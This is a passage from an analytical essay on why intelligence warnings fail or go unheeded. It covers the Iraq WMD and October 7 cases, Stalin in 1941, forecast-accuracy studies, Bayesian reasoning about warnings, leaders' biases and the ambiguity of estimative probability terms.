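- **Chemical weapons:** Analysts noticed tanker trucks at suspected sites and took more frequent sightings as a sign of growing activity. American satellites had also been photographing the sites more often.
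- **Nuclear weapons:** CIA analysts thought that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought another use more likely, and the tubes turned out to be for artillery rockets.

Leaders could read some of these disagreements in the estimate, including a dissent on the nuclear program by the State Department's intelligence bureau. But the drafters stated the main conclusions far more firmly than the evidence allowed. Pressure over Iraq and the public use of the estimate are separate matters. Wirtz, who joined Jervis's review, found no evidence that politicization explained the estimate.

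Jervis thought the analysts' central inference, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, was plausible. Saddam Hussein had possessed such weapons before, and he was obstructing inspectors even though it did him great political harm. Analysts assumed that no rational leader would accept that harm unless he had something to hide. They gave little thought to the possibility that he had given up the weapons but wanted Iran and his domestic rivals to think he still had them. Because they expected concealment, a lack of evidence did little to change their minds.

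Jervis argues that analysts of both Iran and Iraq failed to state their assumptions, consider other explanations that fitted the same evidence, or look for information that might prove them wrong. He thinks better work would have made their judgments "less certain" but not fundamentally different. Betts was similarly forgiving of the Iraq estimate. The mistake about the trucks is harder to excuse, because analysts could have checked whether the satellites were simply taking more pictures.

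### The Hamas attack of October 7, 2023

About 5,000 gunmen from Hamas and other groups crossed from Gaza into Israel on October 7, 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings* reports that Israeli intelligence had known since 2018 of a plan for such an attack, which Israel code-named Jericho Wall, and had obtained a more detailed version in May 2022. Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought that Hamas was using it to build up its forces and that no attack was imminent. Planners at Southern Command imagined several dozen infiltrators in their most extreme scenarios.

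The army published its own investigation in February 2025. According to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*, the investigators found that the military had assumed Hamas was neither interested in a large war nor preparing for one, and had dismissed evidence to the contrary as unrealistic. In the months before the attack, some in military intelligence began to treat the Jericho Wall plan as a concrete basis for operations, but nobody brought this assessment to the directorate's senior officials. The investigators wrote that there had been "no deep discussion of the question: What if we are wrong?" Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, learned of the plan only after the war had begun, although he had once headed military intelligence himself.

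A few lower-ranking people had read the plan correctly. One was a noncommissioned officer whom Israeli media call "V.", who emailed senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack to warn that Hamas had trained for the plan and could carry it out. A lieutenant colonel in intelligence had answered V.'s warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me" (Hanauer and Connell, 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*). In September 2023 the army set up "red teams" to challenge its assumptions about Hamas, but they largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, was not seeking escalation.

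Israeli investigators disagree about how much warning was available. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that one army team found nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". A committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman then reviewed 25 of the army's investigations and interviewed about 80 officials. According to Israel National News, the committee concluded in November 2025 that the army had held high-quality information that could have prompted an alert if it had been analysed professionally. The two findings are partly compatible, because V. warned of a plan and a capability but did not give a date. But the committee's conclusion fits the emails better.

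The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reported on its own failures in March 2025. According to Israel Hayom (2025), its officers had never turned Hamas's invasion plans into a "reference threat", a scenario that guides what an agency collects and prepares for. They therefore failed to connect weak signs from the summer of 2023 with an invasion. On the night before the attack, they noticed that Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza but discounted this because a similar number had become active a year earlier (Michigan Public, 2025).

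That comparison made sense only if the earlier activation was harmless. Zitun reports that Hamas had first planned to invade during the Jewish holidays in the autumn of 2022, so the earlier SIM cards may have been part of the preparations for that postponed attack. If so, the Shin Bet dismissed the new warning by comparing it to an earlier one it had failed to recognise.

The Shin Bet also criticized the government for a policy of calm that let Hamas grow stronger, and for Qatari money that reached the group's military wing, according to Ynet. In February 2026, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu released a 55-page reply to the state comptroller, Israel's public auditor. He wrote that the security services had told him deterrence was working. He quoted the head of the Shin Bet as saying on September 21, 2023 that Hamas did not want another round of fighting, and cited an October 3 intelligence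 summary that, by his account, did not mention an invasion plan. Opposition leader Yair Lapid replied that Netanyahu had ignored repeated warnings, and former army chief Gadi Eisenkot called the quotations distorted and selective, according to Ynet's *Netanyahu denies responsibility for October 7 failures*.

If the quotations are accurate, Netanyahu received mistaken assessments in the weeks before the attack. The quotations do not show what else he received, and Ynet has reported that officials told him about the plan in 2018. He had been saying since 2009 that Israel had deterred Hamas, according to Ynet's *14 years of 'Hamas is deterred'*, so he had not simply absorbed the belief from his advisers. Zitun reports that Netanyahu ordered the army three months before the attack to shift its focus to Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank.

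Hanauer and Connell, who wrote before the official findings came out, blame two failures of leadership. Civilian leaders moved intelligence resources away from Gaza, and defense and intelligence leaders ignored analysts who were right. Their account supports Betts less than it first appears to, because some of the leaders worked in intelligence. The lieutenant colonel who dismissed V. was an intelligence officer, as was the superior who held back Siman-Tov's memoranda in 1973. Both helped produce intelligence, so their errors count against Betts's claim, although the same habit of mind may lie behind their errors and those of politicians.

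Official inquiries have examined soldiers and intelligence officers much more closely than ministers. The Turgeman committee did not examine relations between the army and the political leadership, and a later army panel on Jericho Wall, led by the retired general Roni Numa, had no mandate to. Numa said in July 2026, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas," according to Israel National News. The High Court ruled in June 2026 that the state comptroller had exceeded his authority in parts of his investigation, and the ruling halted several audits, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Englman exceeded authority in October 7 probe, High Court rules*.

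An unofficial civilian commission faulted Netanyahu for ignoring warnings, and also faulted the army and the Shin Bet, according to Ynet's *Civilian inquiry blames Netanyahu, government for October 7 failures*. On November 25, 2026, the Israeli parliament voted 65 to 50 for a preliminary version of a bill to create a state commission of inquiry, which still needs three more readings, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). Until such a commission has questioned ministers and read their files, the evidence may overstate the intelligence agencies' share of the blame.

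### Whether better intelligence would have changed policy

Jervis, who studied both Iran and Iraq for the CIA, also makes a claim that is more favorable to Betts. A RAND reviewer quotes his view that "better intelligence would not have led to an effective policy" in either case. A more careful estimate in 2002 would still have called Iraqi weapons likely, and the Bush administration had other reasons for war. An early warning about Iran would have reached an administration that could not agree on whether the Shah should crack down or compromise.

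Kitchens is less fatalistic about Iran. He writes that an orderly transition had become nearly impossible by October 1978, but that other options might have existed earlier, a claim that cannot be tested.

Jervis's claim fits Iraq better than it fits a surprise attack, as a simple calculation shows. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the threat is real is worth taking when the probability of the threat is greater than C divided by L. If reinforcing a border over a holiday costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 200, the threshold is 0.5 percent. Raising the estimate from 0.1 percent to 5 percent should then change the decision, even though an attack still seems very unlikely. But a president who is willing to invade at any probability above 50 percent will invade whether analysts estimate 95 percent or 70 percent. In 1973 and 2023 Israel had fairly cheap precautions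 available, so better analysis could have made a large difference, although frequent alerts would have raised the cost.

Jervis's claim helps Betts because Betts wrote about the most *crucial* mistakes. If leaders would have chosen the same policy after reading a better estimate, the analysts' errors were real but did not decide the outcome, and the leaders' own premises mattered more. This supports Betts only in part, because it does not show that the producers had the right answer and does not cover the Israeli cases. It can also excuse the leaders, because if no policy could have saved the Shah, their mistakes in 1978 were not crucial either.

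### How accurate ordinary forecasts are

Famous failures are poor evidence of how often analysts are right in their daily work. The best evidence comes from the Canadian study *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts on the Middle East and Africa. Two teams in the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves Canadian government leaders, wrote them (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*). The forecasts covered March 2005 to December 2011 (*Forecasting can be useful, but only if done well*, 2014).

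Each forecast gave a probability as a number as well as in words, so the researchers could compare it with what happened. One of them, writing in Policy Options, gave the examples of "very unlikely" for 1 in 10 and "almost certain" for 9 in 10.

They measured calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 90 percent chance happen about 90 percent of the time. They discriminate well if analysts give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Suppose 20 of 100 possible events occur. An analyst who says 20 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't discriminate at all. Another analyst gives 90 percent to 20 events, of which 18 occur, and 2.5 percent to the other 80, of which two occur. This analyst is equally well calibrated but far more useful, because the forecasts show which events are likely.

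The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The first analyst scores 0.16 and the second about 0.04.

Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts' calibration and discrimination were both very good. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and analysts did better on easier questions than on harder ones. When their probabilities were off, the analysts had mostly been too cautious, whereas the officials in Friedman's study were overconfident. However, Friedman's officials gave their own judgments in a survey, while the Canadian forecasts came from finished intelligence reports.

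In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the study but worried about "apple-orange comparisons" with earlier research, in which political experts had forecast poorly. The Canadian analysts' better results would not prove greater skill if their questions were easier.

The result gives Betts's premise limited support. These analysts were usually right, but on questions where the expected outcome usually occurred. One of the sample forecasts gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Aman's analysts made a similar judgment in October 1973. An agency can miss the war that matters most and still have an excellent average score. If one such forecast among the 1,514 had ended in war, its squared error would have been 0.81, but the average Brier score would have risen by only about 0.0005.

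Later work has added Canadian data but has not shown whether other countries' analysts perform as well. Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed roughly a decade of this research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. They point out that agencies without records of forecast accuracy do not know how good their forecasts are or in which direction they tend to err.

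## How a leader's beliefs shape the reading of a report

An accurate forecast has no effect if the leader reading it does not believe it. Leaders interpret each report in light of what they already believe about the other country, and psychologists have described several ways these beliefs distort their interpretation. Showing that a particular leader was biased is harder, because doubting a report can also be sensible.

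### Five biases in consumers of intelligence

Political psychologists distinguish unmotivated bias, which comes from mental shortcuts and prior expectations, from motivated bias, which comes from wanting a conclusion to be true. A general who dismisses a photograph of massed tanks because he has seen forty harmless exercises shows unmotivated bias. His bias is motivated if he dismisses the photograph because a war would expose his neglect of the border.

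| Bias | What the reader does | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting evidence to existing beliefs (confirmation bias) | Accepts reports that agree with a belief and looks for faults in those that don't | Unmotivated |
| Preference for vivid or personal information | Gives a meeting or a striking image more weight than a table of figures | Unmotivated |
| Overconfidence | Is more certain of a judgment than its accuracy justifies | Mostly unmotivated |
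| Wishful thinking | Thinks an outcome likelier because it would be welcome | Motivated |
| Avoidance of trade-offs | Believes that the preferred policy is best in every respect and has no serious cost | Mostly motivated |

The sorting is approximate, since a leader can be overconfident from habit or because doubt is unpleasant. In *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, a review of the psychological research, Woocher (2008) writes that confirmation bias also affects people with nothing to gain. He also describes how people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can recall or imagine it. They remember the one coup that happened better than the twenty that might have happened but didn't. An unprecedented attack may seem impossible because nobody can picture it.

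### What a warning should do to a belief

Suppose a leader thinks a neighbor has a 5 percent chance of attacking this month. A certain kind of warning appears in 80 percent of the months when an attack is coming and in 10 percent of the months when none is. In 1,000 such months, the neighbor would attack 50 times, and warnings would precede 40 of those attacks. Another 95 warnings would appear in the 950 months without an attack. An attack would therefore follow 40 of the 135 warnings, so a warning should raise the leader's estimate from 5 percent to about 30 percent.

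The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a report is if a claim is true than if it is false, gives the same result. Here it is 80 divided by 10, or 8. The leader starts with odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 8 gives odds of 8 to 19, or a probability of about 30 percent.

If precautions cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10, the leader should take them when the chance of an attack is above 10 percent, even though an attack remains unlikely. Acting on all 135 warnings would cost 135 units and prevent losses of 400, but 70 percent of the warnings would be false.

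A more dismissive leader might start from the same 5 percent but give the report a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The leader's estimate would then rise only to about 7 percent, below the threshold for acting, so he or she would do nothing.

Such a discount can be justified. Treating the ratio as 1.5 amounts to believing that such warnings appear in 53 percent of quiet months instead of 10 percent. A leader who knows that the source exaggerates, or that an enemy plants reports of this kind, could be right to believe that. The discount is a bias if the leader has no such grounds and just finds the report unwelcome or surprising. The 5 percent already accounts for how rare attacks are, so a leader who also marks down the report for that reason counts the same doubt twice.

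Inaction alone does not show which error, if any, a leader has made. Someone who starts at 1 percent and gives the warning its full weight also ends below 8 percent and does nothing. If another, independent warning of the same quality arrives, that leader should now put the chance of attack at 39 percent, while the dismissive leader reaches only 11 percent, just above the threshold.

Readers can also err in the other direction. Woocher describes base-rate neglect, in which people ignore how common an event is. A leader who does this might mistake the 80 percent figure for the chance of an attack. Even a leader who correctly estimates 30 percent may not act, because people tend to prefer a gamble to a certain loss. Taking precautions means a certain loss of 1 unit, while waiting risks a loss of 10 but may lead to no loss at all. Woocher concludes that analysts will tend to overestimate risks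 and policymakers will tend to resist preventive action, though he adds that the research is far from definitive.

### Stalin in 1941

Stalin received 87 separate, credible warnings of a German invasion in 1940 and 1941, by one count in *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of David Murphy's book of the same name. On June 16, 1941, the Berlin station reported Hitler's final decision to attack on June 22, a senior Soviet intelligence officer recalled in *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (Espionage History Archive, 2015). Stalin summoned the officer and his superior the next day. At about that time, Stalin wrote on a similar report that the agent was a "disinformer", according to the historian Kirill Anderson in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*.

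Stalin was convinced that Hitler would not attack before settling the war with Britain. It was reasonable to start by thinking an attack unlikely, since few strategists would choose to fight on two fronts. German deception encouraged Stalin's belief. Murphy reprints two letters in which Hitler supposedly told Stalin that German troops were moving east to escape British bombing, and promised "on my honor as a head of state" not to attack. Steury accepts that some historians may question whether the letters are genuine.

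Stalin's treatment of the warnings is harder to defend. He attributed them to disinformation or provocation. That explanation would make the warnings about as likely whether or not an attack was coming, giving a likelihood ratio close to 1. It was a reasonable explanation for Churchill's warning, because Britain stood to gain from a Soviet war with Germany whatever Hitler intended. But it was a poor explanation for reports from Stalin's own agents in Berlin, or for German reconnaissance flights deep into Soviet territory.

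Enough independent reports should persuade even a reader who discounts each one heavily. Ten such reports with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 58, which would raise a 5 percent estimate to 75 percent. But Stalin did not treat the reports as independent, because he suspected a single conspiracy behind them. According to Steury, even a slight ambiguity then confirmed his belief in how far the conspiracy reached. More warnings could not change his mind because he took each one as further proof of deception.

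It is unclear whether this bias was motivated. Stalin had good reason to want more time, because the Soviet army was badly equipped and the purges had removed many of its officers. Anderson says that Stalin favored reports that predicted a later war, but it is difficult to say whether he believed them or only hoped they were right. Either wishful thinking or a fixed theory about Hitler would have led him to dismiss the same reports.

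The warnings were also less clear than the count of 87 suggests. Anderson describes the information that reached Stalin as very contradictory, and Steury thinks Murphy was too ready to treat every report as a sign of the invasion. German troop movements in July 1940 and Hitler's visit to the port of Gotenhafen in May 1941 may have been unrelated to it. Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, also suppressed or altered reports that did not fit Stalin's preconceptions. Steury still holds Stalin solely responsible for ignoring the intelligence. That seems too simple, since Golikov distorted what Stalin read, although he did so to suit him.

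Hitler had preconceptions of his own, and his intelligence services did little to correct them. In 1942 he told the Finnish commander, Marshal Mannerheim, that if anyone had told him the Soviet Union had 35,000 tanks, he would have called them crazy. He added that he would have invaded anyway.

### The alarm of May 1973

A leader who acts on warnings will often look foolish afterwards, as the 70 percent rate of false alarms in the invented case implies. This happened to David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, a few months before the war of October 1973. Reports reached Israel that spring that Egypt would attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. Elazar took the danger more seriously and put the army on higher alert for several months, at considerable expense, but no attack came during that time.

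The quiet summer raised Zeira's standing and damaged Elazar's credibility. When Zeira's analysts again judged war unlikely in early October, Elazar was less able to insist on calling up the reserves, and he may also have trusted his own judgment less.

One quiet summer should have counted for much less. If, for example, Elazar had put the chance of war at 30 percent and Zeira at 5 percent, someone who had trusted both equally should afterwards have seen only a 58 percent chance that Zeira was the better judge. The reasoning is the same as for the rival teams in the island case. Historians also disagree about whether Egypt meant to attack in May, so the alarm may have been more justified than it seemed.

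Egyptian troops had massed in May without starting a war, so it was reasonable to treat another concentration of troops in October as weaker evidence of an attack. But the Soviet advisers' families also left in October, which had not happened in May, and the earlier false alarm was no reason to discount their departure.

### Which signs leaders and agencies notice

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's long-term intentions over several years, whereas histories of surprise attacks concentrate on a leader's worst misjudgments. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her three cases were British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's views of the Soviet Union, and the second Reagan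 administration's views of the Soviet Union.

Yarhi-Milo tested two common theories. The first is that observers infer a state's intentions from its military capabilities. The second is that they watch for actions so burdensome that a state with different intentions would be unlikely to take them, such as an invasion or a binding treaty. She predicted instead that leaders would rely on their prior beliefs and vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies would rely on what they were best at measuring, usually weapons and troops.

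The records mostly supported her. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, gave the president a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention Soviet military capabilities. Carter concluded that the Soviet Union was expansionist only after it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June, and he took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, who had always seen Soviet leaders as opportunists, thought the invasion was an aberration and did not change his mind.

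After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain had the impression that "here was a man who could be relied upon". Reagan, after four summits with Mikhail Gorbachev, cited his personal impressions as a reason to think that Soviet aims had changed.

American intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions, but all of them based their judgments on Soviet military strength. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had changed their view of Soviet aims by mid-1988, but the agencies' coordinated estimates did not change until mid-1989. The British Chiefs of Staff also based their judgments on military readiness, and in April 1938 they concluded that Germany would not be prepared for war before January 1942.

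In hindsight, personal impressions misled Chamberlain and served Reagan well. Yarhi-Milo does not judge who was right, because that would require knowing what the German and Soviet leaders intended at the time. Her evidence that leaders disregarded their agencies fits Betts's argument, but it also suggests that the leaders sometimes had a reason to do so. Brzezinski complained that the assessments did little to help the president work out what the Soviets were trying to do. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, said he had to accept that a president who had just met Brezhnev might understand him better than the analysts did.

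Yarhi-Milo's evidence has gaps. She looked mainly at coordinated estimates, so individual agencies or officials may have had more influence than she could detect. The British Chiefs of Staff are an imperfect stand-in for an intelligence service, because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job. She also did intelligence work in the Israeli military, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, which gives her a background on the producers' side.

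### How overconfident officials are

Researchers long had evidence on the judgments of a few famous leaders and of the general public, but little on how well national security officials handle uncertainty. Friedman surveyed 1,894 of these officials at four military colleges and schools in North America and Europe. Most were military officers, and many of the rest came from foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. They made 63,130 estimates of the chance that a statement was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

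Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only about 57 percent of the time, while those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280 (lower is better). Answering "50 percent" to every question would have scored 0.250, and 68 percent of the officials did worse. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they had some relevant knowledge, but their overconfidence canceled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

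Friedman found the same pattern in all nineteen groups he tested, among both soldiers and civilians. It also appeared when officials answered in words instead of numbers, and it was stronger for forecasts than for questions about present facts. In one comparison, members of the public who took the same survey were about as overconfident as the officials.

Officials also tended to believe whichever statement they were given. Friedman asked some of them to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others to estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average estimates should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs, the sum averaged 110 percent, and it was above 100 in 244 of them.

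The effect of this tendency on a warning may depend on which question the leader has in mind. An official who considers "they will attack" should, if anything, overrate the chance of an attack, which does not fit easily with the picture of leaders who dismiss warnings. But an official who considers "this is a bluff" will overrate the chance of a bluff. Stalin seems to have been asking whether someone was trying to provoke him.

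The survey measured quick intuitions, but officials take more care over real decisions. Friedman responds that first impressions anchor later judgment, and that leaders under time pressure often have little else to rely on. Group discussion can reduce such errors or make them worse. His sample also included no presidents or prime ministers, so applying the result to them requires assuming that they judge as the sampled officials did.

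A random subset of the officials spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups before they began. Their scores averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). The improvement was real, but these officials still did worse on average than someone who answered "50 percent" to every question.

### Why leaders want more certainty than analysts can offer

Leaders may be overconfident partly because their job requires confidence. In *Why Intelligence and Policymakers Clash*, summarized in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Jervis argues that leaders have to win support for a policy and live with themselves after ordering people into danger. If they show doubt, it can spread to the officials who carry out the policy and doom it from the start. Good analysts, however, point out ambiguities and risks. *The Politics and Psychology of Intelligence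 and Intelligence Reform* (Jervis, 2006) therefore concludes that policymakers always say they want the best intelligence but do not really want it.

The need for confidence helps explain why leaders avoid trade-offs. Jervis gives the example of the Cold War debate over banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Supporters of a ban believed that the tests endangered public health and that a ban would improve American security. Opponents believed that the country needed the tests and that they were not a health hazard. Hardly anyone wanted to think that the policy they favored would make the country safer but kill people, or protect health but weaken security.

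Jervis sees the same pattern before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein was hard to deter, had illegal weapons and had ties to terrorists. It also believed that the war would be cheap, reconstruction would be easy and the effects on the region would be good. These six beliefs are largely separate. If six independent considerations were each as likely to favor a war as to oppose it, all six would favor it only one time in 64.

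That calculation is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because people who find all six points convincing are the most likely to support a war. A change in one person's beliefs is stronger evidence. Vice President Cheney had recognized in earlier years that removing Saddam could throw Iraq into chaos. He later became convinced that it would not, at a time when he also thought removing Saddam was more urgent, though the greater urgency was no reason to expect an easier aftermath. The intelligence agencies did not have a war to justify, and not all of their beliefs supported one. They agreed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but they doubted that it was working with al-Qaeda and expected serious trouble after an invasion.

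Even good news can be unwelcome if it undermines the reason for a policy. President Johnson had justified the Vietnam War by saying that other countries would fall to communism if South Vietnam did, but the CIA told him that they would not.

Leaders who need confidence are also slow to see that a policy is failing. Jervis thinks their resistance grows roughly in proportion to how much failure would hurt them. In 1999 the Clinton administration had no fallback plan when it began bombing Serbia over Kosovo, because officials assumed Slobodan Milošević would give in at once. Senator John McCain said of Iraq in 2007 that it was "so hard for me to contemplate failure" that he could not take the next step.

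Policymakers have their own complaints. James Steinberg, a former deputy national security adviser, writes that they expect firm answers because the country spends so much on intelligence, but are just as annoyed when a confident judgment proves wrong. They also tend to see analysts as naysayers. According to Davis's *Paul Wolfowitz on Intel*, Wolfowitz, a former senior Pentagon official, thought that policymakers must become the senior analysts on their most important subjects. Officials who take that advice will sometimes overrule the agencies for good reasons, but they are also subject to all five biases and may have no one of equal standing to check their conclusions.

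Jervis's argument applies better to carrying out a decision than to making one. A president could privately give a plan a 60 percent chance of success, judge that good enough, and then pursue it with full conviction. Jervis's examples suggest that leaders find this hard, but he chose them to illustrate his argument, so they do not show how often leaders manage it.

### Whether bias is visible only in hindsight

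People rarely look for bias in a judgment that turned out to be right. If Hitler had called off the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, historians might now praise Stalin for refusing to be provoked. Woocher reports that people who know an outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was, and that the effect is stronger when a war occurred than when it didn't.

Archives remove part of this problem because they preserve what leaders received and wrote before anyone knew the outcome. Yarhi-Milo's findings about which signs people noticed would hold even if every leader she studied had been right. But documents can still mislead. Murphy relied on selective collections of Soviet papers. A historian who knows the date of the invasion will also find some reports much more striking than Stalin could have. Leaders may also write down reasons that are not their real ones.

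Experiments deal with hindsight more completely. The answers Friedman's officials gave added up to 110 percent, so they were inconsistent whatever the truth about Boko Haram and ISIS. But an experiment like this can show only a tendency in a group, not that a particular president misread a particular warning.

The best test would compare two leaders who held the same beliefs and then received the same evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the method of updating used in the invented case, they should change their minds by the same amount. Chamberlain and his foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, nearly met these conditions. In March 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, both thought that Hitler's aims were limited. Yarhi-Milo recounts that during the crisis over Czechoslovakia that September, Halifax began to see Hitler as a man dictating terms. Chamberlain did not, and he told Halifax that the change in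 Halifax's view was "a horrible blow". Their evidence was not quite the same, because Chamberlain had just met Hitler in person and Halifax had last met him the year before. Whether Chamberlain was biased depends on how much that meeting should have counted.

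## What is lost between a stated probability and its reader

Even an unbiased leader can misread a sound report, because words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. The analyst and the leader may both be acting in good faith and not notice the misreading.

### "Serious possibility" and "a fair chance"

In March 1951 American analysts concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that an attack that year on Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow, "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that had drafted the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff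 had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates how likely they had thought an attack was. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent, though they had all approved the same wording. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the earlier ones hid similar disagreements.

Because no invasion came, a forecast of 20 percent would have earned a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 80 percent a score of 0.64 (lower is better). The score depends on which probability is assumed, so nobody can say how well the board did.

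Ten years later President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who drafted the report, expected readers to understand "not too good". Kennedy thought the odds were favorable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) takes this account from a 1979 history by Peter Wyden, who found Gray still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. After the landing failed, both men had reason to blame the wording instead of their own judgment, although Gray faulted himself in his account.

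### The official scale

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that assigned a numerical range to each of five expressions of probability. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that the table gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up hope of printing it in every estimate. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, now gives American analysts an official seven-step scale, which they must use when they express a likelihood.

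The table below compares that scale with Kent's. The last column gives typical readings from Mosteller and Youtz's 1990 review of earlier studies. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser used that review to check their own results in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017).

| Expression | Directive 203 (%) | Kent (%) | Typical reading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99 | 87–99 | 86 |
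| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95 | 87–99 | 85 |
| Likely, probable | 55–80 | 63–87 | 69 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55 | 40–60 | 50 |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45 | 20–40 | 16 |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20 | No entry | 8 |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5 | 2–12 | 3 (for "almost never") |

Readers without the scale at hand often misjudge what the analyst meant. They typically take "unlikely" to mean 16 percent, which is below the official range, and barely distinguish "almost certain" from "very likely". These typical figures don't show the disagreement among readers, which Kent also found on his own board.

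The word "unlikely" causes the most trouble in warnings. In the invented case of a neighbor that may attack, a good warning raised the probability of an attack to 30 percent, and precautions were worth taking above 10 percent. On the official scale, an analyst would still have to call that attack "unlikely". Kent noted in 1964 that a 30 percent chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "improbable" makes it sound negligible.

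The scale is also imprecise for very low probabilities. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, criticized an earlier version because "remote" could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. Directive 203 rules out one in ten, but it has no word for probabilities below 1 percent, which presumably include the risk of a nuclear attack in a given month.

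A contributor to The Cipher Brief calls the official scale of probability terms restrictive and cumbersome, and thinks analysts seldom consult it. The same writer suggests that a customer need only know that an event was "likely, and more than probable", although "likely" and "probable" are synonyms on that scale.

### Probability and confidence

Analysts also state how much confidence they have in a judgment, which is different from its probability. Probability is the chance that a claim is true. Confidence describes how good a basis the analyst has for that probability, including the quality of the sources and reasoning. For example, most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads.

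Readers easily confuse probability with confidence. The US government's National Intelligence University (NIU) describes the problem in an internal paper with research up to April 2019. Senior readers complained about confusing confidence statements, and in 2013 a senior intelligence official told analysts to put probability and confidence in separate sentences. ODNI made this a general rule in 2015, but according to NIU the confusion continued.

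The probability analysts state and their confidence in it are connected. NIU gives the example of analysts who write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, then add that they have low confidence in this. The statement makes no sense, because analysts who distrust their evidence have no grounds for near certainty.

In a 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Friedman and colleagues point out that the key judgments contained none of the probability words that the document defined. A reader could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely or only thought the sources were weaker.

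Friedman and Zeckhauser would replace confidence levels with a statement of how far an estimate might move as new information arrives. Suppose analysts put the chance that a terrorist is in a certain house at 70 percent. If they have exhausted their sources, they may expect their estimate to be between 60 and 80 percent a month later. If a promising operation is under way, they might see a 35 percent chance of confirming his presence within the month, a 15 percent chance of ruling it out and a 50 percent chance of learning nothing. The average of those later estimates is still 70 percent (0.35 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.50 × 70), but a leader has a much better reason to wait than in the first case.

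### The estimates of bin Laden's location

President Obama faced a decision of this kind in the spring of 2011, when the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. At a meeting in March, the leader of the CIA team put the chance that he was there at 95 percent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60 percent. Most others said about 80 percent, and a few went as low as 40 or even 30. The lowest figure came from a "Red Team" that was instructed to argue against the evidence. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

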